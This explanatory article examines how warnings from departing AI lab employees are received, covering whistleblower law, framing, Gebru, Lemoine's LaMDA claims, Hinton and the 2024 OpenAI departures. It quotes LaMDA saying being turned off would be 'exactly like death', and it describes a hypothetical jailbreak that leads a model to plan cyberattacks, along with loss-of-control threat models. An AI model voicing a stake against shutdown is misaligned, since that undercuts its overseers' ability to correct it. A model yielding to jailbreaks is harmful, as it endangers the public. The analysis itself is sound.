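# Public reaction to AI safety whistleblowers: how warnings from departing lab employees are received, dismissed and reported

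## What counts as an AI safety whistleblower, and why people speak when they leave

In press usage, an AI safety whistleblower is someone who works or has worked at an AI company and tells outsiders that it is handling the dangers of its technology badly. Since 2020 the best-known examples have come from Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some disclosed a contract or a decision. Others warned about humanity's future, many of them on the day they resigned or soon after.

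Their warnings use a few recurring terms. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. People who warn about it worry that capabilities would then grow faster than people could check them. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. It is a large funder of AI safety work, so opponents of a warning sometimes point to the speaker's ties to it.

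Current employees and AI companies have raised these concerns too. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and pointed out that AI companies had themselves acknowledged such risks.

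### Facts, warnings and resignations

A factual disclosure is an insider's claim about a particular event, document or practice, which others can check. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign contracts against criticising the company or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). Anyone who doubted this could ask to see the exit paperwork. Once an authentic document like that is public, it hardly matters who leaked it or why.

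A risk warning is an insider's judgement that a technology or a course of action is dangerous. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave one when he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. No document can settle such a forecast, so listeners have to ask what the speaker knows about the subject and whether the argument holds. A good survey could confirm or refute Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe, but it would not show whether they are right.

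A protest resignation means leaving a job to register an objection. William Saunders (2024) told the US Senate in written testimony that he had left OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The act expresses a loss of trust, and an outsider can verify little about it apart from the reason. Audiences therefore look at motive, asking whether he left over safety or over pay, a better offer or a quarrel with his manager.

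One person can do all of these things in a single post, and much of the confusion in public argument comes from applying the wrong test. For example, a critic might demand leaked documents in support of a forecast, though documents could not prove it. Similarly, if a company responds to the leak of an authentic contract by questioning the leaker's character, it still has not explained the contract.

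### A law built around illegal conduct

The legal meaning of "whistleblower" is narrower. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, whistleblower laws exist to protect an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and reports it to the authorities. If the employer retaliates, the employee can sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or get their job back. No general federal statute gives private-sector workers in the United States this protection. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, and state laws cover some of the gaps. The most important state law for AI is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. It covers reports of violations of any law or regulation, whether made to the government or inside the company.

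Much of what worries AI safety staff breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case in which a company trains a new model and a routine internal test shows that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), it will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators expect such attacks to cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could evade, publicly misdescribes the test results, and releases the model. An employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold doubt that she has any recourse. Her protection depends on whether anyone could say with confidence, on the day she reported, that the company had broken a law. Nobody could, although a prosecutor might find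 some broad criminal statute to fit the company's conduct after a disaster.

Some laws protect employees who report a danger even if no one has broken a law. LawAI lists such statutes for federal employees, railway workers and employees in Illinois, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add New York. These laws usually require a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is easier to show for a cracked rail than for AI systems that do not exist yet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that employees of a government-run AI programme may struggle to prove such a danger, because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance and experts assess them very differently. The same problem applies equally to private programmes. California has since passed a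 law that protects some warnings about catastrophic AI risk, and a wider federal bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Safety researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) raise concerns every week because the company pays them to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises lab employees, warns in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that an employer could argue such a person was "merely doing their job" and so was not whistleblowing.

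Legal protection also depends on whom the insider tells. According to LawAI, federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a commentary on the federal bill of that name, that American law has never protected employees who take a concern straight to the public. Bullock and Arnold expect that even the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or about highly speculative harms.

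LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring the right employee, and a public description of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it. Executives also fear that broad protection would make their companies unmanageable, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

A researcher who resigns and posts on social media that AI may kill everyone is therefore usually not a whistleblower in the legal sense. She has not reported a crime or gone to an official body, and she may not have revealed any secrets. Newspapers still call her a whistleblower. Critics who object to the label have a fair point about the law, but that doesn't affect whether her warning is true.

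### Why people speak when they leave

Seven people signed the Right to Warn letter by name, and six of them had already left the company concerned. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous.

Money partly explains why employees wait until they leave to speak. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported pay data that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Shares vest on a schedule, so an employee who loses their job for speaking out also loses any unvested shares. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell shares, and that the company controls when these happen and who takes part.

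Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country. Many lab employees hold H-1B or similar visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues point out that dismissal could undo years of progress towards permanent residency. Ron Hira, a professor at Howard University, says in VnExpress' *Foreign tech workers in limbo as US visa crackdown threatens job security* that sponsored workers in general are less likely to refuse their sponsors because they depend on them.

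Confidentiality, by contrast, does not end with the job, so a former employee still may not publish internal test results. Leaving usually restores the freedom to give an opinion, unless the person has signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a former employee to criticise the company. OpenAI's version would have barred criticism for life, even if it relied only on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but employees do not know in advance whether a court will do so. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even where they are unenforceable.

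Departing employees who are allowed to state a conclusion but not the evidence for it will write something general in their resignation letters. A vague letter may mean that the writer has no evidence, or that a lawyer has advised them not to share it, and readers can't tell which.

Loyalty and hope also discourage people from speaking out. The signatories of the letter began by affirming their belief in AI's "unprecedented benefits", and people who joined a lab for that reason do not want to damage the project or their colleagues. They may also think they can do more good inside the lab than outside it. Quartz quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, as saying he left OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" around the arrival of AGI, and Saunders also spoke of losing faith. AIWI looked at six whistleblowing cases in which the person's identity is known,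 and found that people used internal channels before going outside. The sample is small, and it probably leaves out complaints that worked inside the company, since the public would not have heard of them.

Not everyone tries the official channel. An insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". So the silence of staff who remain is weak evidence that they disagree with those who left. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the site OnLabor, mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach. An anonymous survey can include people who would not sign a letter, although worried employees may be more likely to respond.

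### One letter under different headlines

Framing means choosing which aspects of a story to stress, and so suggesting what the problem is and who is to blame. It does not require false statements. The Right to Warn letter is a convenient example because several outlets covered the same short text.

VentureBeat presented the open letter as a corporate scandal, with researchers who "slam" OpenAI over safety. Tom's Guide led with the public danger in *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Quartz reported that Kokotajlo had turned down the confidentiality agreement and given up his equity so that he could criticise the company openly. An editor could have made that a personal drama with the accurate headline "Researcher walks away from a fortune". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), whose headline continued "Protect AI whistleblowers", was closest to what the signatories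 requested.

All four of the letter's demands concern speech: no contracts against criticism, an anonymous way to raise concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. None would stop or slow the building of AI. The phrase "human extinction" appears in the second paragraph, at the end of a list. A reader who saw only the extinction headline would reasonably argue about whether machines can exterminate people, and could dismiss the letter as absurd without learning any of its demands. Coverage that frames the letter as a scandal leads readers to look to OpenAI for a reply, while treating it as a personal drama directs attention to Kokotajlo and makes his character the natural target for attack.

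### Sincerity and accuracy

A motive attack is a reply that questions why a person speaks instead of whether the claim is true. Critics may say that the speaker wants attention, works for a rival, or belongs to a movement. The usual defence is a costly signal, an act such as giving up money, which is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be less willing to do it.

Kokotajlo is the standard example. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and Gantt puts it at about $1.7 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, but he made his choice before he could know that it would, so the risk still counts as a cost.

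Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five sincere critics would give up a sum like that, but only one in a hundred insincere critics would. Seeing somebody do it then multiplies the odds that the person is sincere by twenty. But it doesn't help show whether a sincere critic is right about AI, because critics who are right and critics who are mistaken both believe what they say and are equally likely to give up the money. People may check their reasoning harder when they have a fortune at stake, which would make the sacrifice some evidence that they are right, but probably not much, since people have given up more than money for beliefs that turned out to be false.

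Observers can also interpret the same act in opposite ways. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. President Donald Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By the logic of costly signals, asking for rules that would hurt one's own company is a reason to believe that the person is sincere, but Trump treated it as grounds for suspicion. Some suspicion is reasonable, because an executive who asks for regulation loses nothing until a rule takes effect. But "hoax" is a charge of deceit, and whether the executives are sincere doesn't settle whether they are right about AI.

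A speaker's motive can matter. Most people cannot assess a technical argument about alignment and have to decide whom to trust, so it is sensible for them to ask what a speaker stands to gain. The same question applies to the companies. The Right to Warn letter argues from motive when it says that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Those incentives are a reason to check what a lab says about its own safety, but they do not show that any particular statement is false, just as a book deal or friendships would not show that a departing employee's warning is false.

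## Timnit Gebru, Blake Lemoine and Geoffrey Hinton: three exits from Google, 2020 to 2023

In December 2020 Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, who studied the social harms of AI, after a public dispute over a research paper. In July 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that one of its chatbots was sentient, meaning able to feel. Geoffrey Hinton, who was far more famous than either and whose research underlies most of today's AI, resigned in May 2023 so that he could talk about the technology's dangers. Thousands of people signed a letter supporting Gebru, nearly every expert who commented on Lemoine's claim said he was wrong, and the press and Google itself gave Hinton a respectful hearing.

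### Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether Bender had written anything on the ethics of large language models. These are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text, and Google had begun to use one, BERT, in its search engine. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell and several others. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because, in their view, such a system produces likely word sequences without knowing what they mean, much as a parrot repeats sounds.

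MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) set out the draft's four main concerns. First, training a model takes a great deal of electricity. The draft cited a 2019 estimate that one especially demanding method released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the lifetime output of five American cars. Second, training text from the internet contains racist and sexist language, and there is too much of it for anyone to check. Third, companies put their effort into systems that manipulate language well enough to make money, which leaves less for research on systems that might understand it. Fourth, people mistake fluent text for meaning, which makes it easy to fool them with generated text.

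The paper warned of risks, drawing on published work. It had 128 references, and any specialist could check it. It contained no company secrets or new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Kacholia had told Gebru's manager not to send her the list of objections, so he read it aloud to her. Nobody would say who had written it. On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she told Kacholia that she would remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. She sent the other to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's best-known AI lab, and Platformer's *The withering email that got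 an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. In it Gebru advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference", and said that the order to retract the paper silenced marginalised people.

Kacholia answered the next day. She rejected the conditions, wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and described parts of the message to the mailing list as unfit for a Google manager. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru said that Google had fired her. Both sides could cite her email, which said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her terms. "Fired" describes her exit better than "resigned", because Google ended her employment immediately and gave her conduct as a reason.

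Dean also criticised the paper, telling staff that the authors had given the company's reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks and had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. These are legitimate, checkable objections to the work. MIT Technology Review found that the authors did mention several such efforts and argued that they had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Even if Dean was right about the missing citations, authors normally fix such gaps by revising. Reviewers for an academic conference on fairness and technology later accepted the paper.

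Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest, and eventually about 2,700 employees and 4,300 others signed. People could sign without agreeing with the paper. Simonite reports that sympathy for Gebru grew as copies circulated among AI researchers, many of whom found it neither controversial nor remarkable. Because the paper seemed mild, Google's actions were harder to explain.

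Reporters treated the affair as a matter of research freedom, discrimination, or both. NPR (2020) led with employees who called Gebru's removal "unprecedented research censorship". NPR later reported that she was one of the few Black research scientists at Google and had spent months calling for the company to employ more women and people of colour. Fortune (2020) connected her exit with the silencing of whistleblowers, since the US labour board had accused Google of firing employees to suppress staff activism. In their headlines, MIT Technology Review attributed her exit to a paper, while Platformer attributed it to a "withering email". Depending on which headline they saw, readers might wonder whether Google suppresses research or whether Gebru had been unreasonable.

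One of Gebru's colleagues told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that people avoided certain technical subjects around her for fear of arguments about race and gender. That may help explain why managers wanted her gone, but it has no bearing on whether language models do harm. Simonite adds that even employees who disapproved of her conduct considered Google's response clumsy.

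In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had used a script to collect her own notes on alleged discrimination from her work email. Google said that she had taken confidential documents. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, left for Apple. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and the conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. VentureBeat reported that employees urged Congress to strengthen whistleblower protection for AI researchers. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not acted "with more sensitivity". The protest damaged Google's reputation but did not change its plans for language models. The company decided that research on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from its lawyers and product teams, and in May 2021 it announced a larger role for language models in search.

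Since then the paper's title has become a stock phrase in arguments about AI, and worries about biased training data and convincing falsehoods are now common. People still dispute whether "parrot" fairly describes the far more capable models built since 2020. Gebru founded her own research institute in December 2021. On 30 September 2026 she was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, covered in Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). At least in sympathetic coverage, her account that Google fired her has prevailed. For example, Common Dreams' *Women Fighting Authoritarianism and Corporate Power Honored With Right Livelihood Award* (2026) reported it as fact.

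### Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group. His job was to find out whether LaMDA, an experimental chatbot system, showed prejudice, so he questioned it on subjects such as religion (Michigan Public, *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, 2022). The conversations convinced him that it was sentient. He compared it to a seven-year-old who happened to know physics (Prater, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, 2022), and he set out his case in a memo.

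Lemoine's evidence consisted mainly of transcripts. In a passage reprinted by the writer Max Read, LaMDA generated a statement about a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine asked whether that would be something like death, and the answer was that it would be "exactly like death". Many people found this moving, but it is weak evidence. Lemoine had supplied the comparison himself, and the human writing from which such systems learn is full of characters who fear death, including robots. A program that had learned to continue text plausibly would probably produce these sentences whether or not it felt anything.

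Google put Lemoine on paid leave in early June 2022. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the company's stated reason was that he had breached confidentiality by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and by talking to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as ethical violations. The immunity in US trade-secret law would probably have given him little protection, since mistreating a chatbot is not a crime.

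On 11 June the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's profile of Lemoine, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). The headline put the engineer and his belief first, and AI ethicists' earlier warnings to Google about machines that impersonate people appeared in the line beneath. Read called the story careful and sensitive. Soon afterwards, excerpts from the transcripts spread widely on Twitter, where people could read them without Tiku's reporting.

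Specialists almost unanimously rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that "if artificial intelligence researchers can agree on one thing", it is that Lemoine was wrong. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy*, Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the AI industry, compared such systems to foreign Scrabble players who use English words to score points without any idea of what they mean. His argument was about how LaMDA worked and would apply equally to anyone who made the same claim. A Google spokesperson said Lemoine had been told that there was no evidence of sentience "and lots of evidence against it". This reply also addressed the claim, but that sentence did not describe the evidence, and outsiders could not examine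 the internal system themselves.

Other responses concerned Lemoine as well as his claim. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) observed that people have always been eager to see human traits in machines. This is a fair point about Lemoine's reliability as a witness, because his case rested on his own impression of the conversations. It could explain how he sincerely believed something false. It is not enough on its own to refute his claim, since someone prone to seeing minds in machines could still be right about one of them.

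The ridicule was aimed at both Lemoine and his claim. Kahn's headline reported that experts called the claim "ridiculous", and Michigan Public's said Lemoine thought a chatbot had a soul. He was an ordained priest, which made it easy to treat his view as a religious eccentricity. The Economist illustrated its explanation with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and began with the tropes of science fiction. This framing indicated how seriously to take the story before the audience reached any argument, but it was not itself an argument against sentience.

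Google dismissed Lemoine in July 2022, citing breaches of its employment and data-security policies. He had complained in a blog post that the company was treating him unfairly, as it had treated others who worked on AI ethics. No petition like the one for Gebru followed. Colleagues could defend her right to publish a paper that most of them considered reasonable. To defend Lemoine, they would have had to support a claim they thought false, or at least excuse a breach of confidentiality meant to promote it.

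Lemoine's claim about LaMDA has gained no real support since. The wider question of whether an AI system might one day have experiences that matter morally has become more respectable, and Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025. Interest in that question does not vindicate Lemoine, whose own answer was badly supported. His case did illustrate a warning from Gebru and her co-authors, who had written that fluent text would lead people to find meaning where there was none. Eighteen months later, such text persuaded Lemoine, an engineer whose job was to test LaMDA for faults, that the system was sentient.

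### Hinton's resignation

Hinton was 75 when he left Google. The New York Times announced his departure on 1 May 2023 in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023). According to the article, he and two of his students at the University of Toronto created technology in 2012 that became the intellectual foundation of the systems on which the largest technology companies now stake their future. He was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google (*Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*), though by then he worked there only part-time (Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*).

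Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* listed the dangers Hinton warned of, which were fake images that people could not tell from real ones in the near term, job losses later, and eventually perhaps the end of humanity, if AI learned to read and write code without human involvement. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Fortune (2023) emphasised misuse and quoted him as saying that it was hard to prevent "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. These dangers call for different remedies, because restricting who can use a model might keep it from criminals but would not help if its developers lost control of it.

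Hinton corrected the New York Times the same day. Metz had written that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hinton replied on Twitter that this implied he had left in order to criticise Google, when in fact he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. He added that Google had acted responsibly. The two accounts are close, and a photo caption in Metz's article gave Hinton's reason much as he gave it himself. But the correction changed what people could infer, because a scientist who leaves to criticise his employer presumably knows of something wrong there, and Hinton was saying that he had no such wrongdoing to report.

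Hinton's warning rested on his judgement, and the coverage dwelt on his qualifications to judge. Many headlines used the phrase "Godfather of A.I.", and many mentioned regret. Fortune wrote that he regretted his life's work, while *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* said more cautiously that part of him did. Such regret is persuasive because it runs against the speaker's interest. He gains nothing obvious by saying that his greatest achievement may be a disaster.

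Hinton's opinion reasonably carries more weight than a stranger's, because he understood how neural networks, the technology behind these systems, learn and had watched them improve for decades. But someone can know how to build a technology without knowing how society will use it or how fast it will advance. Hinton himself said he had been badly wrong about the pace. His change of mind is a sign that he responds to evidence, but it also shows that even the best-informed people in the field were poor forecasters.

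Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, which raised his standing further. His prediction about fake images has come true. The idea that AI could get rid of humanity is still a forecast that no event so far could confirm, but the people who take it seriously are no longer mostly outsiders and retired professors. By September 2026, when Coxon's resignation thread reached a larger audience than any recorded for Hinton's interview, the heads of several AI companies were asking for slower development.

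### Present harms and extinction

Some of Gebru's supporters resented the welcome that Hinton received. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had left Google in 2019 after clashing with management over AI ethics and a Pentagon contract. When Google removed Gebru, Whittaker told Simonite that the company had in effect told critical researchers, "We're not going to tolerate it." At the start of May 2023, Hinton told CNN that the concerns of earlier critics such as Gebru were different from his and less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Responding to this remark in Fast Company a few days later, Whittaker objected that Hinton had not stood up for Gebru and Mitchell when they were taking real risks inside Google, where he also worked.

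Hinton's remark is persuasive as a comparison of stakes. If there is even a modest chance that AI will kill everyone, preventing that matters more than correcting a biased search engine, and a scientist with limited time and a large audience might sensibly talk about the worst outcome. Gebru's side can answer that the probability is unknown, while the harms they describe already have victims. In 2017 Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, which led to his arrest. Research that Gebru co-wrote found that facial recognition misidentified dark-skinned women in up to 35 per cent of cases and was almost always right about white men. There could be no comparable record of extinction before it happened.

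But the comparison does not answer Whittaker's complaint that Hinton had failed to support colleagues whose employer had, in her view, punished them for their research. People can defend a researcher's freedom to publish without thinking her subject is the most important one. Many of Gebru's supporters in 2020 found her paper unexciting. If employees had spoken up only for colleagues whose concerns they ranked first, few would have spoken up for anyone. A company that learned it could remove one kind of critic with little protest would also have less reason to tolerate the other kind.

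While she was still a graduate student, Gebru wrote that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among the people who built AI. She thinks talk of future superintelligence flatters the companies, because it presents their products as almost unlimited in power and draws attention away from what they are doing now. People who fear extinction reply that the companies did not invent the danger and that many companies would prefer not to hear about it. Hinton's departure gives some support to both views. He praised Google's conduct as he left, which made his warning easier for the company to accept, but he also told the public that its most important technology might end in catastrophe.

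The two camps want some of the same things. Bender complained that the people who build language models "can't actually get their arms around the data", and those who fear a loss of control say much the same about the behaviour of the finished systems. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher who had worked with Gebru, concluded from the affair that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". A rule requiring companies to let outsiders inspect their models would serve both camps. But they compete for attention, money and the right to define "AI safety", so a ranking of whose fears are serious was bound to cause offence.

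### Why the receptions differed

Jeff Dean spoke for Google in both 2020 and 2023. He told staff that Gebru's paper fell below the company's standard and publicly defended the decision to end her employment. When Hinton left, Dean told the New York Times that Google remained "committed to a responsible approach to A.I." and did not criticize him. Hinton's seniority is part of the explanation, since an executive gains little by belittling such a celebrated scientist, but the target of the criticism probably mattered as much. Gebru had named Google's own product, BERT, more than a dozen times in the paper and had accused her managers of silencing people. Hinton accused nobody at the company. Google could therefore treat his warning as a contribution to a debate and hers as a challenge to its authority.

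The journalists' choice of story also mattered. When Hinton resigned, newspapers reported what he feared, and most of the coverage was about AI. Coverage of Gebru focused on her exit. A reader in December 2020 could follow the whole argument over whether she had resigned and still learn little about training data. MIT Technology Review's account of the paper was valuable because it reported the research behind the dispute. Coverage of Lemoine also focused on the person, an engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient, and gave less attention to the serious question of chatbots that convince people they are human.

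Three cases are too few to isolate a cause. Hinton was a white man at the end of a celebrated career and Gebru a Black woman in the middle of hers, and she and many of her supporters believed that this affected how Google treated her. He also spoke in 2023, when millions of people were using ChatGPT, whereas in 2020 hardly anyone outside the field had knowingly used a language model. Hinton might have had a much smaller audience if he had resigned with the same message in 2020, and there is no way to know how Gebru's paper would have been received in the spring of 2023.

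The sacrifice each of them made is a poor predictor of how they were received. Hinton gave up a part-time post at an age when most people have retired. Gebru put a senior job at risk over a principle and lost it within two days, and Lemoine lost his after ignoring his employer's rules for the sake of a program he believed could suffer. If audiences had judged mainly by sacrifice, they would have listened to Lemoine with more respect. They attended to who was speaking and whether other experts agreed. This worked well for Lemoine's claim, because experts had relevant knowledge of how LaMDA worked and almost all of them reached the same conclusion. It is a less reliable guide to Hinton's forecast, on which equally distinguished scientists disagree.

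## The OpenAI departures of 2024 and the contracts that kept leavers silent

On 17 May 2024, a year after Hinton left Google, two complaints about OpenAI became public. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the company's head of alignment, wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Later that day the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company made departing employees promise never to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI answered Leike by describing its general approach, but it apologised the day after the Vox report and released most former employees from the promise within a week.

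### Sutskever, Leike and the end of their team

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that the company pledged a fifth of its existing computing resources to the problem and hoped to solve it within four years.

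In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever and other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days. Sutskever apologised for his part, and the public saw little of Sutskever afterwards. Reuters reported that the dismissal might be connected to a secret project on machine reasoning. People online, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, began to ask "What did Ilya see?" Some of the public therefore suspected a frightening discovery months before anyone resigned.

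Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI on 14 May 2024, the day after the company presented its GPT-4o model. He wrote that he was "confident" the company would make AGI safe and beneficial. Leike announced his own departure within hours, writing only "I resigned."

Others supplied the explanation. The historian Rutger Bregman wrote sarcastically that there was nothing to see, "Just an exodus of safety researchers". Gary Marcus counted four safety-focused departures "over the last week or so", but Hetzner dated Daniel Kokotajlo's to April and William Saunders's to earlier in the year. Safety-focused employees were leaving, but less suddenly than Marcus suggested. Carroll Wainwright, a colleague of Leike's at OpenAI, wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe.

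Leike explained his reasons in a thread on X that Friday. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* quotes him as saying he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities for quite some time". For months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and effects on society among the neglected subjects. "Over the past years," he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the culture.

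Leike's thread combined a warning about risk with a factual disclosure about his team's computing power. OpenAI's records would show how much the team had requested and received, whereas nobody could look up whether the company was on course to handle AGI safely. Journalists mostly focused on the line about culture. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported the thread the same day but left out the complaint about computing power. "Shiny products" is a fair summary of what Leike thought, but a company can dispute that description indefinitely. If journalists had asked how much of the promised fifth of computing power the team had received, OpenAI would have needed to give a number to answer them.

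Some coverage also conflated Leike's departure with Sutskever's. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reported that both men had left after complaining about safety, although Sutskever had publicly said the opposite.

On the day of the thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and would fold its work into other research. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, because a company might merge a team that has just lost both its leaders without cutting the work, and OpenAI maintained that it was spreading the work across the company. OpenAI did not disclose how many people and how much computing power the research had before and after the change, which outsiders would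 have needed to know to settle the matter.

### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman first posted his appreciation of Leike. On 18 May he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer joint note, which Neowin printed in full. They thanked Leike and said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called early for international governance, and worked hard to release GPT-4 safely. They said it had also adopted a Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for judging how dangerous a new model is, because the future would be harder than the past. They added that they did not know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases" and that delays would be acceptable.

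OpenAI's reply did not mention Superalignment, the promised fifth of computing power or Leike's claim that his team had not had enough, and it included no names, budgets or dates. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) accurately described the reply as "reassurances", and Neowin called it long-winded and vague.

Altman and Brockman argued in the note that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" should guide the way. Neowin took this to mean that OpenAI preferred testing safety on actual products to preparing for a hypothetical future system. On that reading, the disagreement with Leike depends on how AI is likely to fail. If dangerous behaviour first appears in weak models, where people can notice and correct it, releasing products and learning from them is sensible. That approach works badly if the first serious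 failure comes from a system too capable to correct, because then somebody has to do the research in advance. Leike was asking for such research, and Altman and Brockman promised it only in general terms.

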